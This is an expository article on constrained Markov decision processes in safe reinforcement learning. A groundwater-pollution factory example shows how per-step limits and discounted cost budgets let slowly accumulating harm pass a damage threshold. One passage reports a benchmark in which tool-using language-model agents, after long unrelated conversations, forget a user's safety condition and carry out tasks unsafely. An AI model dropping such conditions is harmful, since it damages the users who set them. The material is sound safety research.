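# Per-step, discounted and cumulative cost constraints against slowly accumulating harm

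## Harm that builds up, and how constrained decision processes model it

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions, earns a reward for them, and must keep a separate measure of harm within a limit. It is the standard model in safe reinforcement learning, which studies how agents can learn from experience without causing unacceptable damage. The limit can cap the harm of each decision, the total over a whole run, a total in which later harm counts less, or the long-run average. It can also rule out certain states of the environment altogether. The choice of limit matters most when harm builds up from many small contributions, as groundwater pollution and machine wear do, because no single contribution does the damage.

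### Decisions in sequence

Suppose a computer program decides each day how much solvent a factory releases into the groundwater. The program is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. Time runs in steps, here days, starting with day 0. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and the next state. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) stresses that, unlike in prediction, the agent's choices shape the situations it faces later, so an action with a high immediate reward can be a poor choice over time.

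An episode is a run with a natural end, such as a game or a drone flight that lasts until the battery is empty, and its horizon is the number of steps in it. Bista contrasts episodes with continuing tasks, such as controlling traffic or cooling a data center, which have no set end and therefore an infinite horizon. The factory is a continuing task unless it has a fixed closing date.

Over an infinite horizon, the plain sum of rewards may be infinite, in which case it can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. The usual remedy is to weight a reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a unit of profit counts as 1 on day 0, 0.37 on day 100 and less than 0.01 on day 500. A steady profit of 1 a day then has the finite value 1/(1−γ) = 100. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

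The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, earlier history does not improve the forecast of what comes next. For this to hold when harm accumulates, the state has to include the amount of solvent already in the ground. A policy based only on today's orders and machine settings cannot distinguish clean groundwater from groundwater close to serious damage.

### Adding a cost

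A CMDP keeps all of this and adds one or more costs. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form, which for a single cost reads:

maximize E[Σ_t γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ_t γ^t c_t] ≤ d

Here r_t is the reward at step t, c_t is the cost, d is the limit, and E is the average over the runs the policy might produce. The policies that stay within the limit form the feasible set, and the solution is the best policy in that set. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Altman showed that when there are finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy applies the same rule at every step, though it may have to choose among actions at random. If the agent mixes a cautious action with a higher-reward one, its average cost can equal the limit exactly.

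A constraint separates what the designer wants from what must not happen. A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward. Bista explains that this is weaker because an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still collide if it expects to gain more than 100 points elsewhere.

Many algorithms nevertheless solve a CMDP by using a penalty. They multiply the cost by a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the result from the reward, so λ sets how much reward a unit of cost offsets. The algorithm raises λ while the policy is over its cost limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the policy is under the limit.

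### Harm that passes and harm that stays

Environmental economists distinguish flow pollutants from stock pollutants. *The Environmental Kuznets Curve and Flow versus Stock Pollution* (Lieb, 2004) models a flow pollutant as causing damage immediately and a stock pollutant as harming the environment only in the future. Lieb suggests that this delay may explain why, in the data, flow pollution rises and then falls as incomes grow, while stock pollution keeps rising.

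Noise is a flow. The neighbors suffer while the machine runs, and when it stops nothing remains for the next day's noise to add to. A speed violation is similar, since a car that slows down carries no excess speed into the next minute. Solvent in groundwater behaves differently, and so does wear on a bearing, because each contribution joins what is already there. A single equation covers both kinds:

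H_{t+1} = (1−δ)H_t + c_t

H_t is the accumulated harm present at step t, c_t is the harm that the agent adds during that step, and δ is the fade rate, the share of the stock that disappears in each step. The economics chapter *Regulation Over Time* has the same equation with a persistence rate β in place of 1−δ. Applying the equation repeatedly shows what the stock is made of:

H_t = c_{t−1} + (1−δ)c_{t−2} + (1−δ)²c_{t−3} + … + (1−δ)^{t−1}c_0 + (1−δ)^t H_0

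If δ = 1, the stock consists only of the latest contribution, so the harm is a pure flow. If δ = 0, harm is permanent, and the stock is the starting level plus the sum of all contributions.

When δ is between 0 and 1, old contributions shrink gradually. At δ = 0.01, half of a release is gone after about 69 steps. If the stock starts empty and a constant amount c is added at each step, the stock rises toward c/δ, the level at which the loss per step, δH, equals c and growth stops.

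### The factory in numbers

The controller can release any amount from 0 to 1 unit of solvent a day, and each unit released earns 1 unit of profit. Reward and cost are therefore equal, r_t = c_t. The groundwater starts clean (H_0 = 0), and serious damage begins when more than H* = 100 units have accumulated. The factory cannot pump solvent back out, so no cost is negative.

Suppose the controller releases the full unit every day. If the harm is permanent, the stock reaches 100 after 100 days, and the next release takes it over the threshold for serious damage. With δ = 0.005, the stock passes 100 after 139 days and keeps rising towards 200. With δ = 0.01, it approaches 100 but never exceeds it, so the factory can run at full output indefinitely.

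Permanent harm also limits the total profit that any safe policy can make. Each unit of profit puts one unit of solvent in the ground, so a factory that never exceeds the threshold can make at most 100 units of profit in its lifetime, and the policy can only choose when to make it.

### Five limits

On a single run, the five kinds of limit are as follows.

| Limit | Formula | Quantity under the cap |
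|---|---|---|
| Per-step limit | c_t ≤ κ for every t | the release on any one day |
| Discounted budget | Σ_t γ^t c_t ≤ d | all releases, with weight γ^t on day t |
| Total budget | Σ_t c_t ≤ D | all releases, with equal weight |
| Average limit | limsup_{T→∞} (1/T) Σ_{t<T} c_t ≤ α | the mean daily release over an unlimited run |
| Level constraint | H_t ≤ H* for every t | the solvent present in the ground |

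The term "limsup" covers runs whose mean never settles on one value; it picks out the highest value to which the mean keeps returning.

Each limit has its own literature. Kushwaha and colleagues list per-step limits on the torque of a robot arm, the dose in a medical treatment and the pressure in a chemical plant. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the discounted sum and the mean as two types of cumulative constraint. *The expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* treats undiscounted sums over an infinite horizon. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2023), in *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, design learning algorithms that maximize reward while keeping average costs below user-set thresholds. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), for example, constrains the state by requiring that a function of it never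 be positive. For the factory, that function would be H_t − 100.

### In expectation and almost surely

The formulas above describe one run, but a policy can produce many runs because the environment or the policy itself may involve chance. A constraint holds in expectation if the average cost over the possible runs is within the limit. It holds almost surely if the probability that a run exceeds the limit is zero.

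A budget on expected harm can allow much more harm in a single run than an almost-sure budget of the same size. Suppose harm is permanent and the controller tosses a coin on day 0. On heads it never releases anything. On tails it releases 1 unit a day for 200 days and then stops. The expected total is 100 units, so the policy meets an expected budget of 100. But half of its runs leave 200 units in the ground, twice the damage threshold, and an almost-sure budget of 100 would exclude the policy. *Safe Score Matching* makes the same criticism of the usual CMDP. The CMDP constrains an aggregate over starting states and runs, so even an optimal policy can satisfy the constraint while individual runs violate the safety condition.

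Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this distinction to order the field. They collect seven common formulations. In their judgment the almost-sure ones usually give more safety and less reward, and the choice should depend on how much safety the problem needs. Their seven formulations match the five limits in this way:

| Limit | Expectation or probability of violation | Almost surely |
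|---|---|---|
| Per-step limit | expected cost at each step, under a threshold that may change with time | cost at each step, in two versions: fixed threshold and changing threshold |
| Discounted budget | expected discounted sum | discounted sum on every run |
| Total budget | expected discounted sum, with the discount factor set to 1 | discounted sum on every run, with the discount factor set to 1 |
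| Average limit | none | none |
| Level constraint | expected discounted number of steps in unsafe states; or probability of ever entering an unsafe state | the same probability, with zero as the limit |

The survey uses discounted sums over episodes of fixed length, but Wachi and colleagues note that the main ideas extend to infinite and undiscounted cases, and the total budget row relies on that extension. The average limit is missing because, in an episode of fixed length T, capping the mean at α is the same as setting a total budget of αT. An average limit is a separate kind of limit only when the run has no end.

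For the level constraint, the designer labels every state with more than 100 units of solvent in the ground as unsafe. One formulation in that row counts the days above this threshold, and the other, a joint chance constraint, depends only on whether any such day occurs. Neither counts units of solvent. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected undiscounted number of unsafe steps, so capping the expected number is a conservative way to cap the probability.

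When harm is permanent, the substitute can be very cautious. A policy might have a 1% chance of crossing the threshold 50 days before the end of an episode. If it crosses, solvent that never fades stays above the threshold for all 50 days, so the expected count of days above it is 0.5, fifty times the probability of crossing. A designer who accepts a 1% risk and caps the expected count at 0.01 would reject this policy.

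The seven formulations also overlap. Wachi and colleagues prove that cumulative constraints can be written as step-by-step constraints with a changing threshold, which at each step equals the remaining budget.

The expected discounted sum is the most common formulation in practice. Among the representative works that Wachi and colleagues tabulate, 22 use it, against 24 for the other six formulations together. Kushwaha and colleagues assume expected cumulative cost through most of their survey, and *SGPC* (2026), which proposes a safe learning algorithm, starts from the same discounted form. Wachi and colleagues explain the preference by noting that the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so if both use the same discount factor, the reward and the weighted cost combine into a single sum that ordinary learning algorithms can handle. That is a good reason for an algorithm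 designer to choose this formulation, but it is unrelated to how harm behaves over time.

### Opposite weights

A discounted sum weights the release on day k by γ^k, so day 0 counts most and each later day counts less. In the accumulated level H_t, the same release has weight (1−δ)^{t−1−k}. The newest release counts in full, and the release on day 0 counts least because it has had the longest time to fade.

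For example, let δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and suppose the factory releases 50 units during its first 100 days. The early schedule releases 1 unit a day for the first fifty days, and the late schedule does so for the last fifty. On day 100, 23.9 units remain in the ground under the early schedule and 39.5 under the late one. The discounted cost is 39.5 for the early schedule and 23.9 for the late one, so the late schedule has the lower discounted cost even though it leaves the groundwater dirtier on day 100. If the solvent never fades, both schedules leave exactly 50 units, but their discounted costs still differ.

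No choice of γ below 1 removes the conflict. With a clean start, the level can take the form of a discounted sum times a factor common to all releases:

H_t = (1−δ)^{t−1} × Σ_{k<t} (1/(1−δ))^k c_k

The "discount factor" in this sum is 1/(1−δ), which equals 1 for permanent harm and exceeds 1 for harm that fades. Permanent harm should therefore be weighted equally at every step, and fading harm should be weighted more heavily at later steps. The standard CMDP instead gives later steps less weight. Kushwaha and colleagues write that the expected cumulative form covers cases such as total resource consumption. This is true if γ = 1, which their definition permits, but at any lower value the sum is no longer the total.

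Damage to the groundwater begins on the day H_t passes 100, whether that is day 101 or day 10,000. How well a cost constraint protects against it depends on how closely the constraint's weights match those in H_t.

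## Limits on each step

A per-step limit requires c_t ≤ κ every day. It is the simplest of the five limits to enforce, because a program between the agent and the environment can check each proposed action against κ before it takes effect. But when harm builds up as a stock, many permitted actions can still add up to serious damage.

### Checking and correcting actions

If the agent chooses from a list of actions, a program can remove every action that would violate the safety specification at each step and let the agent pick from the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls such a program a shield. When costs are uncertain, the check needs a margin for error. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) allow an action only if its estimated cost plus a bound on the estimation error stays within that step's limit. If no action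 qualifies, the agent makes an emergency stop and receives a penalty for the action that led there.

For continuous actions, such as an amount of solvent, the usual method is projection. The program replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest allowed action. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe learning algorithms, gives the formula for the Safety Layer, a projection method from 2018. For a single cost it reads:

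minimize ½‖a − a_prop‖² subject to c_{t−1} + g(s_t)·a ≤ κ

Here a_prop is the agent's proposal and a is the action that reaches the environment. The left side of the constraint forecasts the cost by adding a learned term, linear in the action, to the previous step's cost. The factory needs no forecast because the cost of a release is the amount released, so the projection reduces to min(a_prop, κ). With κ = 0.5, the projection reduces a proposed release of 0.8 units to 0.5 and leaves a proposed release of 0.3 unchanged.

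Projection can make learning harder. Proposals of 0.6 and 1 both lead to a release of 0.5 and a profit of 0.5, so the agent's reward gives it no reason to prefer 0.6, which is closer to the limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the correction.

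Per-step limits can provide safety during training as well as afterwards. A per-step cost depends only on the present state and action, whereas a cumulative cost also depends on future actions, and so on a policy that is still changing. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues observe that algorithms with safety guarantees during training typically use per-step constraints, while those built on cumulative constraints usually aim to meet the safety requirement only once learning has converged. They also judge per-step constraints easier to handle in both theory and practice.

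But how well the program prevents harm depends on the set of actions it allows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) distinguishes actions that meet a safety constraint now from the set of actions that keep the system safe at all later times. That set may depend on the state. For the factory, it would shrink as solvent builds up in the ground, but a constant κ allows the same release on day 10,000 as on day 0.

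### The stock under a constant limit

If harm is permanent and the groundwater starts clean, the stock after T days is the sum of T releases, each at most κ:

H_T = c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{T−1} ≤ κT

A factory that releases κ every day reaches this bound. With κ = 0.5, the stock reaches exactly 100 after 200 days, and the next release takes it over the damage threshold, although the factory has never violated the daily limit. Lowering κ to 0.1 delays the crossing until after day 1,000, but any constant limit above zero eventually allows it.

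If the harm fades, the bound becomes a geometric series:

H_t ≤ κ[1 + (1−δ) + … + (1−δ)^{t−1}] = (κ/δ)[1 − (1−δ)^t] < κ/δ

The level therefore never exceeds κ/δ, however long the factory runs. The limit κ is safe for an unlimited run exactly when κ/δ is no higher than the threshold H*, or κ ≤ δH*. If κ is higher, a factory that always releases κ will eventually cross the threshold.

This holds even if the groundwater is already contaminated, as long as the contamination starts at or below H*. If H_t ≤ H* and c_t ≤ δH*, then H_{t+1} ≤ (1−δ)H* + δH* = H*, and the same argument applies at every later step.

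A factory that releases 0.5 units every day fares as follows at four fade rates:

| Fade rate δ | Highest safe κ | Ceiling κ/δ at κ = 0.5 | Stock passes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none above zero | none | on day 200 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 250 | on day 255 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 100 | never |
| 0.01 | 1 | 50 | never |

For δ = 0.002, solving 250(1 − 0.998^t) = 100 gives a crossing day of t ≈ 255. The record of releases is identical in all four rows, so an inspector who checks only that record cannot tell which factories are safe. Anyone who sets κ implicitly relies on an estimate of δ. A designer who believes that 0.5% of the solvent disappears each day will choose κ = 0.5, but if the true rate is 0.2%, the limit fails within nine months.

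Measuring each action more accurately doesn't help either. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend at most $100 on any one purchase and $250 in a day. Three $90 purchases in a day would each meet the first limit but together exceed the second. Enforcing the daily limit requires a record of earlier purchases, which a program that checks each purchase separately doesn't have, however accurate it is. The example is illustrative and doesn't measure how often this happens. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) makes a similar point about state-by-state safety labels, which can miss a vehicle's average speed over a period. The missing information could be added to the state, like the solvent in the ground in the factory example, but a limit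 on c_t alone still wouldn't use it.

An agent is most likely to use its full allowance where harm and reward go together. *Completion vs Optimality* (2026) studies decision problems in which damage never decreases and the action with the highest immediate reward always adds to it. The factory is an example, since each unit of solvent brings a unit of profit. A controller that maximizes profit under a per-step limit alone will release κ every day, which is the worst case in the derivation.

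The bounds also require the limit to hold on every run, not only in expectation. Suppose δ = 0.005 and a coin toss on day 0 decides whether the controller releases 1 unit every day or nothing. The expected release is 0.5 units a day, which meets the safe limit from the table, but half of the runs pass 100 after 139 days.

Even a correctly chosen limit reduces profit, because it applies from the first day, when the ground is clean and could hold much more. At δ = 0.005, the factory could release one unit a day for 138 days before the stock came close to 100, then drop to 0.5 units a day. Under κ = 0.5, it earns half as much over those 138 days and never makes up the lost 69 units of profit.

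### Limits on the risk of each step

Often the designer cannot rule out a violation and limits its probability at each step instead. Such risks also accumulate. If each of 1,000 independent steps carries a 0.1% risk, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

The cumulative probability of harm passes one half at the 693rd step. If each step is a day, this happens within two years, even though the risk on any one day looks negligible.

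Without independence, Boole's inequality still gives an upper bound. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(V_1 or V_2 or … or V_T) ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T

If every p_t is at most p, the bound is pT. This has the same form as κT for permanent harm, and for a similar reason, since later safe steps cannot undo a violation. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the inequality to extend a guarantee for a short stretch of driving to a longer one, and concludes that the total probability of violation grows at most linearly with time. The bound is useful over a short horizon, but at 0.1% a step it reaches 100% after 1,000 steps and no longer rules anything out.

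The gap between the bound and the true probability depends on how violations overlap. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, work out the two extremes. If no two violations can occur in the same run, the sum is exact. If all N violations always occur together and are equally likely, the true probability is 1/N of the sum. If violations are independent, a bound of 1% corresponds to a true risk of about 0.99%.

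Risk can stop compounding across steps when the checks share a source of error. For example, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the error bound in their check holds, with a stated probability, for all states and actions at once. Every check that relies on the bound is sound if it holds, but many may fail together if it doesn't. The chance of failure therefore does not grow with the number of checks.

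The opposite case, in which some fresh risk remains at every step, is the subject of a theorem by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. They consider an agent that repeatedly meets opportunities to violate a safety constraint. Suppose that at the k-th opportunity, whatever the history so far, an agent that has stayed safe has at least probability ε_k of violating the constraint. The probability that it is still safe after n opportunities is then at most

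(1−ε_1)(1−ε_2)…(1−ε_n) ≤ exp(−(ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_n))

If the sum of the ε_k grows without limit, the right side goes to zero and an eventual violation is almost certain. The risks don't have to be independent, because each ε_k already holds for every safe history. Any constant risk, however small, meets the condition, but a risk that shrinks fast enough does not. For example, if the risks are independent and equal to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to 1, and the agent has about a 29% chance of staying safe forever.

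Shen and colleagues also measured a source of such risk in language-model agents that use software tools. In their tests, a user requests a task with a safety condition, such as backing up a file before deleting it. A harmless conversation of 56 to 160 messages on other subjects follows before the user asks the agent to resume the task. Nobody attacks the system, and the condition still applies. The benchmark has 103 such scenarios, in areas including email, finance and file management. The researchers ran each scenario with and without a reminder of the condition in the final request, and counted a failure when the agent completed the task safely with the reminder but unsafely without it.

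This happened in 11.5% of matched pairs for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%). Rates across the seven models ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%. The observed rate for GPT-5.5 fell to zero with a safeguard that restored forgotten conditions to the agent's instructions, then checked each proposed action against those conditions and the record of earlier actions.

The theorem assumes a lower bound on the risk that persists throughout one continuing run, and the experiment does not establish one. It measures how often agents fail when they resume a task once, in scenarios built around a dangerous action. Putting 11.5% into the formula as a constant risk per step would assume that premise without showing it. Shen and colleagues themselves present the theorem as giving a sufficient condition for violation, which not every agent need meet.

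There is also evidence that failures in long runs are unevenly spread. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It cites coding agents whose failures cluster at a particular stage of the work and show warning signs beforehand. It also cites a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but in others broke down and rarely recovered. If runs divide in this way, a long safe record is evidence that a run is one of the safer ones, and its remaining risk may fall fast enough that the theorem no longer applies.

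Longer tasks can still be more dangerous. *SafeManip* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots that handle objects, found at least one violation in 12% of runs on the simplest tasks in one task collection and in 60% on the longest. In a second collection, which had no long tasks, the rate stayed below 11%. The benchmark's developers attribute the rise to the mix of tasks and do not treat it as a general rule.

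For a stock, clustered violations can be worse than independent ones, even though fewer runs have any. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps with an average risk of 0.1% each, there is one violation per run on average, and under independence 63% of runs have at least one. The average is the same if 5% of runs have 20 violations each and the other 95% have none. If each violation spills 10 units of permanent solvent into clean ground, it takes 11 spills to pass the damage threshold. Under independence, that happens in about one run in a hundred million. In the clustered case, it happens in 5% of runs, each of which leaves 200 units in the ground. Clustering therefore raises the chance of serious damage from almost nothing to 5%, while cutting the chance of any violation from 63% to 5%.

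### Dividing the threshold by the lifetime

A designer who knows that the agent will operate for T steps can keep the stock from passing the threshold H* by setting the per-step limit to κ = H*/T. The stock can then reach at most κT = H*, whatever the agent does within the limit. For example, if the threshold is 100 units, a factory that will close after 1,000 days may release 0.1 units a day. The guarantee holds at every fade rate, since fading can only lower the stock.

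If the harm does fade, this limit is stricter than necessary. Setting the geometric series equal to H* at step T gives the highest constant limit that is safe for that lifetime:

κ = δH* / [1 − (1−δ)^T]

The per-step limit approaches H*/T as δ goes to zero, and δH* as T grows. With δ = 0.002 and T = 1,000, the limit is 0.23, more than twice the 0.1 given by H*/T.

Designers divide up risk in the same way. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating and monitoring risk from AI systems, splits a permitted probability of failure equally among three kinds of risk and all the steps of its horizon. If each share is respected, Boole's inequality guarantees that the total probability of failure stays within the permitted limit. The paper describes the equal split as easy to implement but not necessarily efficient.

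The per-step limit is inefficient because unused shares don't carry over. Suppose the factory has orders on only 200 of its 1,000 days, each requiring half a unit of solvent. Filling them all would release 100 units, exactly what the ground can take. Under κ = 0.1, however, the factory can release at most 20 units on those days, and the allowance for the other 800 days is lost. An order that needs a full unit in one day could never be filled, although it would use only 1% of the ground's capacity.

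Ono and colleagues illustrate the same loss with a racing car that must keep its probability of hitting a wall during the race below 0.1%. A driver who spreads the risk evenly keeps the same distance from the wall everywhere. A better driver goes close to the wall at the corner, where that shortens the route, and stays well away on the straight, where going closer gains nothing. Both can meet the same limit on total risk, but the second finishes sooner. Ono and colleagues' planner therefore chooses the route and the risk at each step together, limiting only the total risk.

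In a control problem with a permitted failure probability of 3%, *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) found that dividing the allowance equally among the steps left the true risk far below 3%. An algorithm that redistributed the shares brought it close to 3%. Boole's inequality overstates the total risk only slightly when risks are this low and violations are independent, so most of the caution in an equal split probably comes from steps that don't need their share. A limit that adjusts to the remaining budget would avoid this by making unused allowance available to later steps.

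The repair also depends on the factory running for as long as planned. If it closes on day 400, it leaves at least 60 units of its allowance unused. Suppose instead that it has released 0.1 units every day, and on day 500 the owner decides to run it for a total of 2,000 days. Only 50 units remain for the next 1,500 days, so the daily limit has to fall to 0.033 units. If nobody lowers it, the stock can pass 100 units after day 1,000 even though every release is within the limit.

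## Discounted budgets and the shrinking weight of late harm

Under a constant per-step limit, any allowance the agent doesn't use on one day is lost. A budget caps the total instead, so the agent may release a lot on one day and little on the next. The standard CMDP discounts later costs in that total, so at common settings of the discount factor γ and the cap d, the constraint allows a great deal of late harm.

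### Why designers discount costs

Discounting keeps an endless sum of costs finite, as it does for rewards. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) bounds both sums by the largest single-step value divided by 1−γ.

Discounting also helps learning to converge. Many algorithms estimate a value function, which gives the expected discounted sum from each state onward. They improve the estimate with the Bellman update, which adds the immediate cost to the discounted estimate for the next state:

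V(s) ← E[c + γV(s′)]

Each round of updates over all states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, an error of 100 falls below 1 within 459 rounds. At γ = 1, this bound no longer guarantees that the error shrinks. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) traces discounting to Richard Bellman, who developed the theory behind these updates in the 1950s, and calls it "a kind of mathematical hack".

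*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) brought the discounted budget into deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy. Because cost has the same form as reward, the paper defines value functions for cost as it does for reward. At each update, its algorithm, CPO, searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that stay close to the current policy and have an estimated discounted cost of at most d. CPO was the first general-purpose algorithm for constrained policy search to guarantee that every policy during training would nearly meet the constraint.

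That guarantee relies on discounting. The bound on how far an update can overshoot the budget has (1−γ)² in its denominator, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the bound about 100 times looser if nothing else changes.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei then proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for research on safe exploration, and released a set of test tasks called Safety Gym. The definition of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has changed little since. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a single discount factor γ below 1 for both reward and cost.

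### What late harm costs

Suppose γ = 0.99 and d = 25, and the agent causes harm only once. The largest harm that fits within the budget is d/γ^t:

| Step t | Weight γ^t | Largest single harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 68 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 3,805 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 579,000 |

Raising γ stretches the table without changing its shape. At γ = 0.999, the weight reaches 0.000045 at step 10,000.

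The effect appears at realistic settings, such as those of one CPO experiment. A simulated humanoid earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside a safe zone. Runs lasted up to 1,000 steps, with γ = 0.995 and a budget of d = 10. Leaving aside a safety margin that Achiam and colleagues added to the cost, a robot that leaves the zone at the start uses up the budget after 10 steps. If it stays inside for the first 573 steps, it can be outside for the remaining 427. These figures are calculated from what the budget permits, and the trained robots may not have behaved this way.

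For the factory, a budget of 25 is what a designer might plausibly choose. Suppose the owner plans to run it for 400 days and the solvent is permanent, so that 0.25 units a day would bring the stock to 100 at closing time. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a permitted rate into a discounted budget with a formula that, over a long run, simplifies to

d ≈ rate/(1−γ)

which here gives 0.25/0.01 = 25. The formula assumes that costs arrive evenly over time, but the constraint doesn't enforce this. These three schedules all stay within the budget:

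| Schedule | Discounted cost | Released in 400 days | Stock reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a day from day 0 until the budget runs out | 25 | 28.6 | never |
| 0.25 units a day forever | 25 | 100 | after 400 days |
| nothing for 138 days, then 1 unit a day forever | 24.98 | 262 | after 238 days |

If the factory stays open past day 400, the steady schedule still meets the budget while the stock rises without limit. Under the last schedule, the factory stays clean for 138 days and can then run at its physical maximum forever, because the weights from day 138 onward sum to γ^138/(1−γ) = 24.98. If fading is too slow, it only delays the damage. At δ = 0.005, the stock under this schedule passes 100 after 277 days. A profit-maximizing agent might not choose to wait, since discounting shrinks its late profits too.

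A smaller budget delays permanent full output but doesn't prevent it. The constraint still allows full output forever after n days without any release, where n is the first whole number with γ^n/(1−γ) ≤ d. That wait is 368 days for d = 2.5 and 597 days for d = 0.25, so each tenfold cut in the budget adds about 229 days. Only d = 0 rules out such a schedule, but it also forbids any release at all.

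Georgiev and colleagues prove a related result for planning problems in which a robot should reach a goal at the lowest total cost. In their example, the robot can be at positions 0 to 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, and costs stop at position 5. Walking there from 0 costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted cost is 10 for staying and about 11.4 for walking, so staying ranks as the better plan even though its undiscounted cost is infinite.

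At a discount factor of 0.95 the order reverses, so a good choice of γ can avoid this particular failure. That doesn't work for the factory, because for every γ below 1, some late schedule defeats it. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) also argue in *ACPO* that discounting safety costs in general encourages algorithms to find policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term, and they cap long-run averages instead.

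### Why an unspent budget grows

To see why waiting makes so much room, consider how much the factory could release today with what is left of its budget. By day t it has used Σ_{k<t} γ^k c_k. Since a release today has weight γ^t, the rest is enough for

z_t = (d − Σ_{k<t} γ^k c_k)/γ^t

units today. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, give this formula for the remaining budget. Releasing c_t and moving to the next day gives the update rule that Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use to track it:

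z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ, starting from z_0 = d

Dividing by γ increases the unused budget each day, like interest on a bank account. At γ = 0.99, the increase is about 1% a day, so the unused budget doubles every 69 days. A factory that releases nothing starts with a budget of 25 units and has 50 on day 69 and 100 on day 138. From then on, it can release 1 unit a day and its budget will stay at 100, because (100 − 1)/0.99 = 100. The steady schedule releases 0.25 units a day, which keeps its budget at 25.

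The groundwater pays no such interest. The room left below the damage threshold is R_t = H* − H_t, and the equation for the stock gives

R_{t+1} = R_t − c_t + δH_t

If harm is permanent, the last term is zero and the room never grows. If harm fades, the ground regains only as much room as the amount of harm that has disappeared, so the room never exceeds H*. Under the 138-day schedule, the account and the room are both 100 units on day 138. A hundred days later, the room is zero but the account is still 100.

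Requiring the budget to hold almost surely does not change this. Sootla and colleagues require z_t to stay at or above zero at every step with probability 1, which excludes policies that stay within budget only when a run happens to have low cost. But the 138-day schedule involves no chance and its z_t never becomes negative, so it still meets the requirement.

Sootla and colleagues set the safety discount factor γ to 1 in all their own experiments with this method, so their results do not test a budget that grows. They also divide the account by d and write that the result stays between 0 and 1. This is true for safe runs with γ = 1, but with γ = 0.99 the result would reach 4 after 138 clean days.

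### Charging the level instead of the release

A designer might try to repair the budget by charging the agent for all the solvent in the ground each day instead of only that day's release. The constraint becomes

Σ_t γ^t H_t ≤ d_H

where d_H is the budget for the level. A unit released at step t enters the stock at step t+1 and is charged again at every later step, less whatever has faded. Its total charge is a geometric series:

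γ^{t+1}[1 + γ(1−δ) + γ²(1−δ)² + …] = γ^{t+1}/(1 − γ(1−δ))

At γ = 0.99, this comes to 99γ^t for permanent harm and about 50γ^t for harm that fades by 1% a day. Each release counts for much more than before, but its weight still shrinks by 1% for every day of delay. If the ground starts clean, the new constraint is therefore the old one with a different budget, d = d_H(1 − γ(1−δ))/γ. For permanent harm, d_H = 2,475 corresponds to d = 25, so the 138-day schedule passes again.

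A natural way to choose d_H leads to an even weaker limit. A stock that stands at the threshold of 100 units forever has a discounted cost of 100/(1−γ) = 10,000, so a designer might set the budget there. But a factory that releases 1 unit of permanent solvent every day from day 0 has a discounted level of only

Σ_t γ^t t = γ/(1−γ)² = 9,900

It stays within the budget even though the stock passes 100 on day 101 and grows by 1 unit a day forever. Discounting gives the early days, when the ground is nearly clean, enough weight to offset all the later ones.

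Counting 1 for each day above the threshold fails in the same way. If permanent solvent rises above 100 on day 138 and stays there, the discounted count of days above the threshold is 24.98, which a budget of 25 permits.

### A process that may end at any step

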